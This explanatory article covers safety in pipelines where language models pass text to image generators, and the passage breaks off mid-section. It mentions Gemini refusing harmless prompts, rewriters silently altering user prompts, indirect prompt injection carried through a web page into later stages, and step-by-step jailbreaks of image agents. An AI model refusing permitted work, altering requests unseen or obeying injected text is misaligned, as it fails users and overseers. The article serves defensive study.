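# Safety and security of AI agents that pass their own text to story and image generators

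## What is a chained story-and-image pipeline, and where can it go wrong?

A chained story-and-image pipeline is software that turns a short request into an illustrated story by passing text from one generative model to another. A language model writes the story. The same model, or a second one, splits the story into scenes and describes each scene, and an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures. Each step, or stage, takes the previous stage's output as its input. The user sees the finished book or video, but often nobody reads the text passed between stages.

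An agent usually runs such a pipeline. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call and with what input. A tool might be a web search, a file store or another model. The language model can only produce text, so it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. In a story pipeline, many of these calls go to a generation service, an outside system that returns a story, image or video for a given input. The application reaches the service over an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs.

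This arrangement raises problems that a chatbot talking to one person mostly avoids, because one system acts on text that another model wrote. Security engineers use "trust boundary" for a point where data passes from a less trusted component to one that acts on it, and a story pipeline has one at nearly every handover.

### A picture book, stage by stage

One example is an app that makes 12-page picture books. A parent asks for a bedtime story for a seven-year-old about a fox cub who is afraid of the dark, with some real facts about foxes. The agent searches the web, opens a page about foxes and starts work. The table shows what happens to page 5 at each step of the chain.

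| Stage | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The parent's typing | Two sentences of free text |
| Web research | The request and the text of a web page | Notes: foxes can hear a mouse under leaves; many have a white-tipped tail |
| Story | The request and the notes | Twelve short passages. Page 5: "Fern crept out of the den. It was very dark, but she could hear a mouse." |
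| Storyboard | The story | Twelve scene records, each with a page number, characters, setting and action |
| Image prompts | The storyboard and a description of each character | Twelve tool calls, one for each picture |
| Images | One prompt at a time | Twelve image files |
| Assembled book | The story text and the image files | A web page or a printable file |

The tool call for page 5 might look like this. The format is JSON, a plain-text notation that stores data as named fields.

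```json
{
  "tool": "generate_image",
  "arguments": {
    "page": 5,
    "size": "1024x1024",
    "prompt": "A small red fox cub with a white-tipped tail and a blue scarf stands outside a den at night, ears raised, moonlight on fallen leaves, soft watercolour"
  }
}
```

The white-tipped tail came from the web page, whose author knows nothing of the book, and the model added the blue scarf. The request no longer includes the child's age, so the image service receives a description of a fox at night with no sign that the viewer will be seven. The "page" field has twelve sensible values and "size" has a handful, but "prompt" can hold any text.

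### Published systems and what their reviewers check

*StoryAgent* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2024) describes an early version of this design for video. The user supplies a prompt and a few short clips of a character. A language model, called the agent manager, picks the next agent from a fixed list based on which agents have finished. The story designer writes a script with one description per shot. The storyboard generator turns each description into a still image. A text-to-image model draws the scene, a segmentation tool then finds the outline of the main figure, and an image-editing model repaints that area with the user's character. The video creator receives the descriptions, the stills and the original clips, and animates each still.

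A fifth agent, the observer, reviews the results between steps. The work moves on when the observer approves or after a maximum number of rounds, so a result can go forward without approval. The observer is built around an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how good a picture looks. Hu and colleagues also tried Gemini and GPT-4o as judges on five test cases, with poor results. In one case, Gemini gave 8 out of 10 to a storyboard from a rival method and 4 to the frames of the original cartoon. They made the observer optional and bypassed it in their own experiments because repeated generation takes time. In a short passage on social impact, they list deepfakes and copyright as concerns and suggest forensic analysis as a remedy, which would have to come from outside the pipeline.

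*MM-StoryAgent* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to the picture-book app. It is an open-source pipeline that makes narrated video storybooks for children, using agents that exchange data as JSON. The pipeline first simulates a conversation of up to three turns between an amateur writer and an expert. One agent turns the conversation into an outline, and another expands the outline chapter by chapter, reading the earlier chapters before writing each new one. Separate agents then produce the pictures, speech, sound effects and music, and a final agent assembles the video.

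To make the pictures, one agent lists the main characters and writes a short description of each. Another converts each page of the story into an image description, leaving out dialogue, thoughts and plot. The system then replaces each character's name with the matching description. "Fern", for example, would become "a small red fox cub with a white-tipped tail", because an image generator can't draw Fern from the name alone. Three human raters scored how well the images matched the story on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 2.77 when the story text went straight to the generator to 3.47 with the full system.

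A reviewer checks each image description and can send it back, for at most three rounds. Its instructions are to keep the description concise, keep what is visual, remove what is not, and retain the characters' names. None of them concerns whether the picture suits a child. Because the names must stay in during review, the swap has to come afterward, and the generator receives a combined text that the reviewer never saw in that form. The speech agent has no reviser and reads the story aloud as written. Xu and colleagues scored their stories for attractiveness, warmth and educational content. In their ethics statement, they concede that the system may produce biased or illogical stories and suggest that users add their own detection process.

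A third system, *VisAgent* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), lets users confirm or correct the list of scenes and characters before it writes any image prompts. A "reflection agent" then compares the prompts with the story and reports deviations. This comparison measures fidelity to the story, so if the story contains something unsuitable, a faithful prompt will contain it too.

These research prototypes focus on picture quality, so their brief treatment of safety is unsurprising. It still matters to developers who use one as a template, because they could easily mistake a box marked "reviewer" in its diagram for a safety check.

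Commercial products now chain stages as well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 21, 2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds live web search to image generation and makes several images from a single prompt. Much of the fox book's chain, from research to drawing, can therefore happen inside one product. Unlike the research prototypes, this product has dedicated safety checks on the request, on the text and images that enter the image tool, and on the finished picture. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, these checks caught most but not all of the violating images.

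### Why a model's output deserves so little trust

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community best known for its ranked lists of software risks, calls a handover without proper checks *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It defines the problem as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before other components receive them. A book title that breaks the web page displaying it is one example. OWASP separates this from overreliance, which concerns how far people depend on an answer being accurate and appropriate. A book that tells a child foxes hibernate would fall under overreliance.

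OWASP reasons that whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so a system that passes the output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to the systems behind the model. Its first recommendation is therefore to treat the model like any other user and check what it sends to backend functions, as one would check text a stranger enters in a web form.

But which user? A language model takes in the developer's instructions, the parent's request and the fox page as a single stretch of text. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, whom ReversingLabs quotes, points out that instructions and data share one channel, so that every mitigation lowers the probability of an injected instruction taking effect without bringing it to zero. In a passage that Fidelis Security reproduces, OWASP itself writes that an agent "cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from attacker-controlled content."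 Any sentence the model has read may have shaped any sentence it writes. If T stands for the trust that a text deserves before anyone has checked it, then

T(output) ≤ min { T(developer's instructions), T(parent's request), T(fox page) }

The story deserves no more trust than the fox page, its least trusted source, and anyone who can edit that page can influence the story. The same limit applies to later stages. The storyboard stage never opens the web page, but it reads a story from a model that did, and the image prompts come from the storyboard. After three handovers, the text may look like the app's own work, but it deserves no more trust than it did at the start.

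This is a limit on what to assume, not a prediction. Most web pages about foxes contain only information about foxes, and most of the stories will be fine. A check can also raise the level of trust for some fields. If the app accepts only a whole number from 1 to 12 as the page number, it hardly matters who influenced the number, because the worst outcome is a picture on the wrong page. No such rule works for the prompt field, because it has to accept a description of any scene a story might need.

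### Validation, sanitisation and moderation

Validation means testing data against stated rules and rejecting what fails. For example, the app might require exactly twelve scene records, each with a different page number, and reject a storyboard that has only eleven.

Sanitisation means altering data so that the next component cannot treat it as a command or be harmed by it. Suppose the parent calls the book "Fern <the Brave>". A web browser treats text in angle brackets as formatting code, so the app has to replace the brackets with codes that display as brackets. Otherwise, the browser will leave "the Brave" off the cover, and it could also run hostile text as a script.

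Moderation means judging whether the meaning of a text or image breaks a content policy. A painting of a fox in a steel trap, with blood on the snow, can have the correct size and format and a valid file name, so keeping it out of a bedtime book requires judging what it shows.

OWASP's entry covers validation and sanitisation. Its common examples involve system commands, browser scripts, database queries, file paths and email templates. None involves a frightening picture, so a team could follow the entry fully and still release the picture of the fox in the trap.

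OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on August 3. Improper output handling is still on it but has dropped from fifth to tenth and last place, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Prompt injection remains first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, the risk that comes with a model's tools and permissions. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the project had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. The drop is not a good reason to worry less about output handling here, because the ranking covers all kinds of LLM applications, while a story pipeline does little except pass one model's output to the next component. Unbounded consumption, which is more directly relevant to the fox book, rose from tenth to sixth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, because an attacker can trigger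 expensive computation at almost no cost. A two-sentence request to the picture-book app triggers twelve image generations, and more if a reviewer keeps sending pictures back.

### What travels down the chain

Harmful content is the most obvious thing a handover can pass on. The fox page may describe how hounds kill a fox. The parent asked for real facts, so the detail enters the notes, and a version of it can reach the story and then a picture.

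Instructions can also pass from one stage to the next. In indirect prompt injection, instructions are placed in material the agent reads, such as a web page containing a sentence addressed to any language model that reads it. The model may act on the sentence at once or copy it into its notes, where the next stage will read it.

Malformed data can cause failures even without an attacker or an unpleasant subject. If one scene is missing from the storyboard, leaving eleven, and the assembly program matches pictures to pages by counting, every picture after the gap lands beside the wrong text. Adversa AI, a security vendor, notes that natural-language interfaces make the boundaries between components porous, so malformed outputs become malformed inputs downstream. A language model that receives a garbled scene description will usually produce something from it, whereas a traditional program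 would often stop with an error.

Each kind of check misses something here. Validation detects the missing scene but not the hounds. Moderation may flag the hounds, but it doesn't check the number of scenes. An instruction in plain English can pass validation, moderation and sanitisation, because it can fit the required format, violate no content policy and contain no special characters.

OWASP treats the spread of such faults as a risk in its own right. "Cascading Failures" is the eighth entry (ASI08) in its list for agentic applications, which plan and act with little supervision. This list is separate from the one for LLM applications. OWASP (2025) describes false signals moving through automated pipelines with escalating impact. SC Media summarizes the entry as an initial defect growing to affect the whole system, with symptoms such as rapid propagation and spread from one customer's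 data to another's. The initial fault can be a decision the model based on something it made up, tampered data in an agent's memory, a hostile prompt or a bad reply from a tool. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* explains that the category is distinguished by how a fault spreads, whatever its origin.

MM-StoryAgent has this fan-out built in. It puts the same description of the fox into every prompt in which she appears, which keeps her looking the same from page to page but would also copy any bad detail into each prompt. Its image model also attends to earlier pictures while drawing the next one to keep them consistent, so a flaw in an early picture could also spread to later ones this way.

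A fault in a description shared by every page affects books differently from independent faults on separate pages, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose any given description has a 1 in 100 chance of containing something unsuitable. If the twelve scene descriptions go wrong independently, about 11 books in 100 will have at least one bad page (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114), and nearly always only one. If the fault is in the description of the fox, who appears on every page, only 1 book in 100 goes wrong, but all twelve of its pages are bad. The average number of bad pages per book is 0.12 either way. Checking the fox's description once, before the app copies it, can replace twelve later checks for that fault, but catching faults that arise page by page requires checking every page.

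## What does a language model change when it rewrites a request for an image generator?

The image model may receive a different prompt from the one the picture-book app sends for page 5. Many generation services first pass the request to a language model, which expands or alters it. This step, called prompt rewriting, resembles the way MM-StoryAgent replaces "Fern" with a description of a fox, but it happens inside the service, after the app has checked its own prompt.

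Services rewrite prompts because image models follow detailed descriptions more closely than vague ones. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, a help page for developers who use OpenAI's DALL·E 3 image model, gives the example of a six-word request, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewritten prompt has 86 words and mentions a setting sun, the Space Needle, parks, the water of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. In adding this detail, the language model also made choices that the user had left open, such as the time of day.

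The same request can produce different rewrites. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation for its Imagen models, a request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat returns two rewritten prompts, one with a tuxedo and the other with a black jacket and a "slightly chaotic" background. Rewriting is on by default for the four Imagen 3 and 4 models that the page listed in September 2025, and Google warns that switching it off may lower image quality. But for the fast version of Imagen 4, Google recommends switching it off for complex prompts, because leaving it on may produce undesirable results.

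OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes two ways to use the company's current image models. An app can send a prompt straight to the image model, or send it to a general language model that calls the image model as a tool. In the second case, the language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance", according to OpenAI's documentation of the tool. If the picture-book app works this way, a second language model will revise the prompt that the app's agent wrote.

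### Page 5 before and after a rewrite

The agent's prompt for page 5 was "A small red fox cub with a white-tipped tail and a blue scarf stands outside a den at night, ears raised, moonlight on fallen leaves, soft watercolour". A rewriter might turn it into the text below, an invented example with more kinds of change than a typical rewrite.

> A soft watercolour of a small red fox cub with a blue scarf, standing alone outside a den at dusk, moonlight on fallen leaves. The cub's ears are flattened and its eyes are wide with fear. Bare branches reach toward it like claws. In the distance, a little blonde girl in a nightdress holds up a lantern.

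| Agent's prompt | Rewritten prompt | Kind of change | Effect on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| "soft watercolour" at the end | The same words at the start | Moved | Probably none |
| "white-tipped tail" | Missing | Dropped | The page loses a real fact about foxes, and the cub may look different on other pages |
| "at night" | "at dusk" | Softened | The picture no longer fits the line "It was very dark" |
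| "ears raised" | "ears are flattened" | Reversed | Fern is cowering when she should be listening for a mouse |
| No mention of company or mood | "alone", "eyes are wide with fear" | Intensified | A curious moment becomes a frightening one |
| No trees | "Bare branches reach toward it like claws" | Detail added, also intensifying | The background becomes threatening |
| No people | "a little blonde girl in a nightdress" with a lantern | Character and personal attributes inserted | A child who is not in the story appears outdoors in the dark |

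The new text contains nothing violent or sexual, so a general content filter would probably not block it. It is still a poor choice for a bedtime book about a fox who fears the dark. The rewriter could not adjust for the child's age because the agent's prompt does not give it.

### Rewriting as a safeguard

OpenAI presented rewriting as one of several protections when it released DALL·E 3. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the prompts for the image model, removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects in generic terms and specifying attributes for people. For example, a request for LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player as a jockey".

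Removing a name from the prompt did not always keep the person out of the picture. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes generated public figures who were not named in the request. It added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that checked the finished image. It then tested the full system on 500 requests from an early trial, chosen as likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still produced one. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without a public figure. Rewriting may account for some of those pictures, but all the protections ran together, so the test did not measure the effect of rewriting alone.

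OpenAI also tried passing the prompt through a second language model after ChatGPT had written it. It gave each setup a combined score for how well the prompts met its guidelines. The tuned version of ChatGPT scored 64.0 alone, 75.3 with GPT-4 as the second rewriter and 77.1 with a specially trained GPT-3.5. These scores are useful only for comparison with one another. OpenAI launched without the second pass, citing speed, performance and user experience. A service making twelve pictures per book would have to run that pass twelve times for each book.

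*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) independently tested DALL·E 3 from the outside and found that its rewriting stage softens harmful prompts. But rewrites vary from run to run, so a developer can't assume that any particular prompt has come out milder.

### Can rewriting make a harmful request worse?

The opposite worry is that a language model will add harmful details when it enriches a prompt. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this while comparing two kinds of image generator. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. A multimodal large language model handles text and images in one system and usually has a better grasp of language.

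Leng and colleagues gathered 1,184 prompts intended to produce unsafe images. Two diffusion models and five multimodal models each made ten images per prompt, for a total of 82,880. The researchers turned off external safety filters to measure the models' own tendencies. OpenAI's Moderation API then labelled each image as safe or unsafe. On a sample of 400 images, its labels matched human judgments 89.2% of the time.

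The multimodal models generally produced more unsafe images. On a set of long, complex prompts, the average share of unsafe images was 20% and 28% for the two diffusion models, and ranged from 30% (TokenFlow) to 61.3% (Janus Pro) for the multimodal models. The ranking depends partly on which classifier judges the images. When Leng and colleagues used a second classifier, which had matched human judgments only 73.5% of the time, the multimodal model Janus had a lower share of unsafe images than both diffusion models on the same prompts. Finished products also have protections that this test left out. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode had the lower rate of violating images.

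Leng and colleagues tested whether the multimodal models made the prompts more toxic before drawing them. They asked three of the models to rephrase the long prompts, then scored the results with the Perspective API, which rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The other two models could not produce text in their image-making mode.

| Prompts | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Original long prompts | 0.368 |
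| Rephrased by Bagel | 0.247 |
| Rephrased by Janus | 0.210 |
| Rephrased by Janus Pro | 0.117 |

All three models made the wording milder on average, so Leng and colleagues judged enrichment an unlikely cause of the unsafe images. Janus Pro wrote the mildest text of the three but had the highest share of unsafe images when it worked from the original versions of the same prompts, so the mildness of a model's text appears to be a poor guide to the safety of its images.

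The experiment has limits that matter for the picture-book app. It used about 30 prompts, all explicit from the start, so it is little evidence of whether a rewriter would intensify a harmless prompt. An open request to rephrase a text may also produce something different from the expansion inside a model when it generates an image. Finally, a toxicity score measures abusive wording, so the frightened fox and the claw-like branches would probably score close to zero.

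Leng and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that diffusion models often fail to understand complicated prompts and return damaged images, which a classifier counts as safe. To test this, they wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 50 unsafe prompts, replacing the unsafe words but keeping the structure. The two diffusion models returned damaged images for 80.0% and 66.0% of the unsafe prompts and for 75.5% and 66.5% of the harmless ones. None of the multimodal models exceeded 5.5% on either set. The rates barely changed without the unsafe words, so those words were not the main cause of the damage. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

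A translation test gave a similar result. When the long prompts were in Chinese, both diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures because they failed to interpret the text, while the multimodal models still did.

Under this explanation, some image models have been safer by accident, because they could not follow what the user wanted. A rewriter that turns a confusing request into a clear description could remove that protection, even if it softens the language. Leng and colleagues scored only the wording of the rephrased prompts, so it is still unknown whether this effect exists or how large it is.

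Adding detail to a prompt, even harmless detail, can make the resulting image harder for detectors to recognize as AI-generated. In one test, GPT-4o expanded 1,000 photo captions in two rounds, and seven image generators made pictures from each version. A detector trained on output from all seven correctly identified 93.4% of TokenFlow's pictures when the captions were short, but only 79.9% after both rounds of expansion. The diffusion models' pictures remained about as easy to detect as before.

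### Attributes that nobody requested

Rewriting can also change which people appear in an image. In early trials of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so it tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely. The tuning sometimes overcorrected. In a prompt about tiny potato kings, ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the crowd of potato citizens. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own or conflict with what the user wants. The same mistake could easily happen in a book in which every character is a fox.

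Rewriting can also make images more stereotyped. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) reports that image systems that use a language model to interpret the prompt showed a stronger demographic skew than systems that do not, at every level of prompt complexity. The paper attributes much of this to the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the language model to interpret and expand what the user typed. Removing those instructions significantly reduced the share of words associated with demographic bias in the text decoded from the language model. Rewriting can therefore make pictures more varied or more stereotyped, depending on instructions that users rarely see.

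When a prompt leaves out an attribute, the image model has to supply it, and the results are still unbalanced. Leng and colleagues gave their multimodal models ten sexual prompts that didn't mention gender. Two human annotators judged that 80% of Bagel's pictures showed women and 82% of Janus Pro's showed men.

Google's Gemini app provided a very public example in February 2024, when Google paused its generation of images of people after it produced some inaccurate or offensive pictures. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, described what happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had launched the feature three weeks earlier and tuned it to show a range of people when asked for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for people in a particular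 historical setting. Separately, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Users had not asked for this change to their requests and did not see it happen. Raghavan calls it "tuning" and does not say whether Gemini changed the text of their prompts. PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time* reports, as unconfirmed, a social media post's claim that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" before the image model received the prompt. *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*, in Tech Policy Press, notes that Thao Phan and Fabian Offert had already found evidence in 2022 that DALL·E 2 added diversifying words to users' prompts.

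### A verdict on the request does not cover the rewrite

Suppose a moderation check approves the agent's prompt for page 5, which is 27 words about a fox listening in the moonlight. The rewriter then expands it to 57 words, adding a terrified cub and a child with a lantern, and the image model receives these additions even though the check never covered them. A check might also block a harsh request that the rewriter would have made harmless.

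Rewrites also vary randomly, so approval of one does not extend to the next. If the app asks for two candidate pictures per page, the agent's 12 prompts for a 12-page book can become 24 different rewrites. If the agent rewords a prompt after a refusal, the new version needs its own check too.

Some systems check the rewritten prompt. Microsoft describes a content filter for DALL·E 3 that runs after the rewrite and before image generation. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) proposes checking prompts both before and after rewriting. The system first identifies unsafe prompts and classifies each one as explicit content, a conflict with values or harmful intent. A language model then rewrites the prompt under instructions specific to that category. The new version replaces the original only if it passes a second safety check. This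 design rewrites only prompts that failed the first check, whereas an ordinary rewriter also expands harmless ones. Those prompts need a check after rewriting just as much, because the rewrite can add unsuitable details to an approved prompt.

An app can run its own check only if it can see the rewritten text. Microsoft and OpenAI return it in a field called "revised_prompt". Google Cloud returns it only when the original has fewer than 30 words. The page 5 prompt has 27, but if the agent added "beside her sleeping brother", it would have 31, and the app would receive a picture without the text that produced it. When Microsoft's and Google's services return the text, they send it with the image, so the app can use it to withhold a picture from the book but not to stop the service from making one. Developers who want to approve the final wording in advance can switch off Google's rewriter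 and do any rewriting themselves.

Checking the rewritten prompt is not enough to tell whether the image is safe. OpenAI found this when training DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual images. It first labelled the training images by whether a text check had flagged the users' prompts, but flagged prompts could produce safe images, so many labels were unreliable. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a tool that analyzed the images themselves. The share of harmful images that the classifier caught (its recall) rose from 83.0% to 89.8% on images from an early trial. On a separate test set, the share of harmless images that it wrongly flagged fell from 16.9% to 9.6%.

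In newer systems, some of the rewriting may leave no text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation embedded in the language model, which can draw on all of the model's knowledge. Such a model could make the cub look frightened without writing the word "frightened", so a check would have to rely on the picture alone.

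## How can harmless requests and harmless steps end in a harmful story or picture?

A harmless request can produce an unsuitable page when a rewriter makes the fox cub frightened. It can also do so in several ways without a rewriter or an attacker. Some arise because each stage passes on only part of what it received, and others because people and software usually judge a book one piece at a time.

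### When a sentence becomes a picture

Prose can leave out most of what a witness would see. Suppose page 7 reads, "Fern found what was left of the farmer's chicken." Few parents would object to reading that aloud. But an image generator has to fill in how much of the chicken is left, how much blood there is and how close the viewer stands, because the sentence specifies none of these.

Gemini Storybook, which Google launched in August 2025, turns a short request into a ten-page illustrated book, much like the picture-book app. Laura Holmes, a former Google product manager, reports in Publishers Weekly's *Google Launches Personalized Gemini Storybook App to Industry Concern* (2025) that her requests for stories about mermaids and aliens produced several images containing nudity. An image generator has to draw a mermaid clothed or unclothed, even if the story doesn't mention what she wears.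 Storyboard18's *Google's new "Storybook" AI tool creates illustrated stories, but with quirky results* describes a picture in which spaghetti sauce resembled a "cartoon crime scene". Holmes may have a commercial interest because she founded her own storytelling app, and a few striking examples don't show how often this happens.

Safe prompts about ordinary subjects seem to produce unsafe pictures only rarely. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same image model on collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe. They gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. About 1% of the pictures from safe prompts were unsafe, whichever collection the model was trained on. Across all the prompts, the share rose from 16.6% for the cleanest collection to 26.4% for the most contaminated. They also found that the share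 of unsafe output from 17 publicly released models rose by about 6 percentage points a year, but nine in ten of their prompts were adversarial, so the trend is weak evidence of what parents would see.

A 1% rate is low enough that mistakes by the safety classifier could account for much of it. But if the rate is real, the risk adds up over a book's twelve pages.

Harmless requests can lead to harmful videos much more often when they concern risky subjects. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, tested a small open video model without safety filters. An automatic judge found harm in 23.8% of the videos made from plainly harmless requests about risky subjects (confidence interval 17.3% to 31.9%). The figure for ordinary control requests was 2.7%, which the researchers attribute to the judge's false positives.

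Requests with an unsafe intention that never named the harm produced harmful videos 21.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the harmless requests. A filter on the request text also barely distinguished the two groups, blocking 21.8% of the requests with an unsafe intention and 20.8% of the harmless ones. These rates come from one video model, and a commercial image service with its own checks may do much better. But children's stories often involve ponds, stoves, hunters and forests at night, so a picture-book app can't count on getting only requests about safer subjects.

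Even a prompt with a harmless subject can lead to an explicit picture. *Beyond the Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper on making image models safer, uses a test set of 50 prompts that each consist of a country's name and the word "body". The paper calls these prompts "linguistically benign", and a check for offensive words would find none in them, but they reliably lead image models to produce nude or otherwise explicit pictures.

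### Context that stays behind

An image generator usually receives one scene at a time. In the bedtime-story app on Google's *Storybooks* page, for example, Gemini writes a ten-page story and then an image prompt for each page, and the app sends these prompts to the image model Imagen. The generator has no access to anything a page's prompt leaves out, even if the story states it clearly one page earlier. The invented examples below show how this can go wrong.

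| In the story | In the image prompt | What the picture may show |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1 introduces Tom as the farmer's grown-up son. On page 6 he chops wood. | "Tom chops wood with an axe, children's book style" | A small boy swinging an axe |
| "There was no wolf behind the tree." | "A fox cub looks at a tree with no wolf behind it" | A wolf behind the tree |
| "Mother Fox laughed her head off." | "Mother Fox laughing her head off" | A fox without a head |

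Tom's age is missing from the prompt because the story gave it only once, five pages earlier. The wolf prompt includes the negation, but it also gives the generator the word "wolf". Describing only what should be visible, such as an empty patch of moonlit grass behind the tree, avoids this problem. In the last example, the storyboard stage copied an idiom that a human illustrator would have understood.

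A stage can also remove context on purpose. MM-StoryAgent, for example, strips dialogue from its image descriptions, but the dialogue may contain the innocent explanation for a scene. If Fern's brother says, "Let's play statues!" and Fern lies down without moving, the remaining description shows one cub standing over another's motionless body. The printed page will show the dialogue beside the picture, but a seven-year-old may well look at the picture first.

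An app can reduce these losses by sending certain facts with every scene, such as the reader's age, each character's age and whether an event is real or imagined. It has to choose those facts carefully, because a detail sent with every scene can also cause problems.

### Details that travel too far

Readers expect a character to look the same throughout a book, and makers of story tools know this. Some online children's book generators offer character profiles, according to Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?*. Users also ask for consistency. In *Kemlo and the Gravity Ray Gun*, a blogger called bat (2025) told Gemini to match the characters' appearance, and even the position of their name badges, to an attached image.

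A profile can also record something that should have lasted for only one scene. Suppose Fern scratches her nose on a bramble on page 3. An agent that writes her profile after reading the whole story might describe "a small red fox cub with a bleeding scratch on her nose". The picture for page 12, where Fern falls asleep in her mother's arms, would then show her still bleeding, with no bramble to explain the scratch. Keeping permanent features in the profile and temporary ones in the scene records would prevent this.

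A profile can also preserve an accidental choice. Publishers Weekly reported that Holmes found Gemini Storybook drew fair-skinned children unless she specified otherwise. If an app takes a character's profile from the first picture, it will repeat that choice on every later page and in any sequel.

### Stories that drift from their opening

A language model continues a story by reading the text so far and writing what plausibly comes next. Because each new passage becomes part of the text it reads, a slight change of mood can grow with each page. Fern hears a rustle on page 2, sees a pair of eyes on page 4 and smells hounds on page 6, and by page 9 the hounds are digging into the den. Each page follows sensibly from the one before, so a check that compares neighbouring pages would find nothing wrong. Comparing page 9 with the parent's request would reveal the problem. An outline written in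 advance, like MM-StoryAgent's, also limits how far a story can drift.

The game AI Dungeon publicly showed how hard such stories are to control. Players typed an action or a line of dialogue, and a language model wrote the next part of the adventure (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, Wired). The Utah startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using OpenAI's technology and gained early access to a more powerful model in the summer of 2020.

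TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* reports that, soon after the upgrade to GPT-3, Latitude's founder, Nick Walton, noted that the game had begun piecing together stories involving children in sexual situations. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* focuses on the players, who were using the model to produce text that could be classified as child sexual abuse material. Both accounts can be true, because the player and the model each built on what the other had written. The Wired report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, adds that such models learn from billions of words from the web, some unsuitable for minors. Checking only what the player typed would therefore have missed anything the model introduced.

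After OpenAI raised its concerns, Latitude launched a filter for sexual content involving minors on April 26, 2021, without telling players. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that players soon noticed more of their stories being flagged. Latitude later said in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have excluded the fantasy violence common in adventure games. It built its own and later described the result as "poorly executed". False positives made it difficult to create stories, even for players who understood OpenAI's policy. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), players were also angry that the company ran keyword searches on their private stories and that moderators read them.

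Keyword filters work particularly poorly for children's books. A filter that looked for a child's age near a word such as "bed" would block the parent's request for a bedtime story for a seven-year-old.

In August 2021, Latitude announced that requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models, so that play could continue. Latitude now generates several possible continuations for each input and shows one that passes its own filter, according to AI Dungeon's guidebook. That filter mainly targets content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. A picture-book app could use the same method to replace a bad page without refusing the whole request, but its filter would need a much broader standard. It would also have to judge each candidate page against the story's opening as well as the latest page, because a series of small, harmless-looking changes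 could still lead to a harmful ending.

### Two harmless parts, one harmful page

Sometimes harmless parts are harmful only in combination. Suppose page 8 reads, "Fern found her supper beside the old stump. It was delicious!" and the picture shows a happy fox cub beside some red mushrooms with white spots. The text is harmless, and so is the picture, since many children's books show such mushrooms. But a seven-year-old who sees them together could conclude that a poisonous mushroom is good to eat.

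Researchers used this dependence between words and pictures to build the test data described in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026). They took harmful images with text on them, replaced the text with positive phrases that suited the scene, and kept 971 of the results as harmless counterparts. If new words are enough to make an image harmless, checking the picture without its words can't determine whether the whole image is harmful. But the replacements don't show that the original words were harmless by themselves, so in some images all of the harm may have been in the text.

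A tool-calling image agent can also take steps that are each harmless but together produce a picture that violates policy, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *OrchJail*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

#### ConceptGuard's tests on text and images

*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies video generators that take both a picture and a text prompt. The picture sets the opening scene, and the text describes what happens next. An animated version of the fox book could be made this way, with the picture of Fern outside her den as the first frame.

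Their dataset, ConceptRisk, covers 200 unsafe concepts, with 50 each for sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. For each concept, the language model Grok-3 wrote 40 pairs of unsafe prompts, each with one prompt for an image and one for the video's text, along with safe rewrites of both. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the images, and people removed the poor ones. This gave 8,000 sets of matching safe and unsafe material. The researchers used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They tested three pairings: unsafe text with an unsafe image, unsafe text with a safe image, and safe text with an unsafe image.

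The detector works before the video exists:

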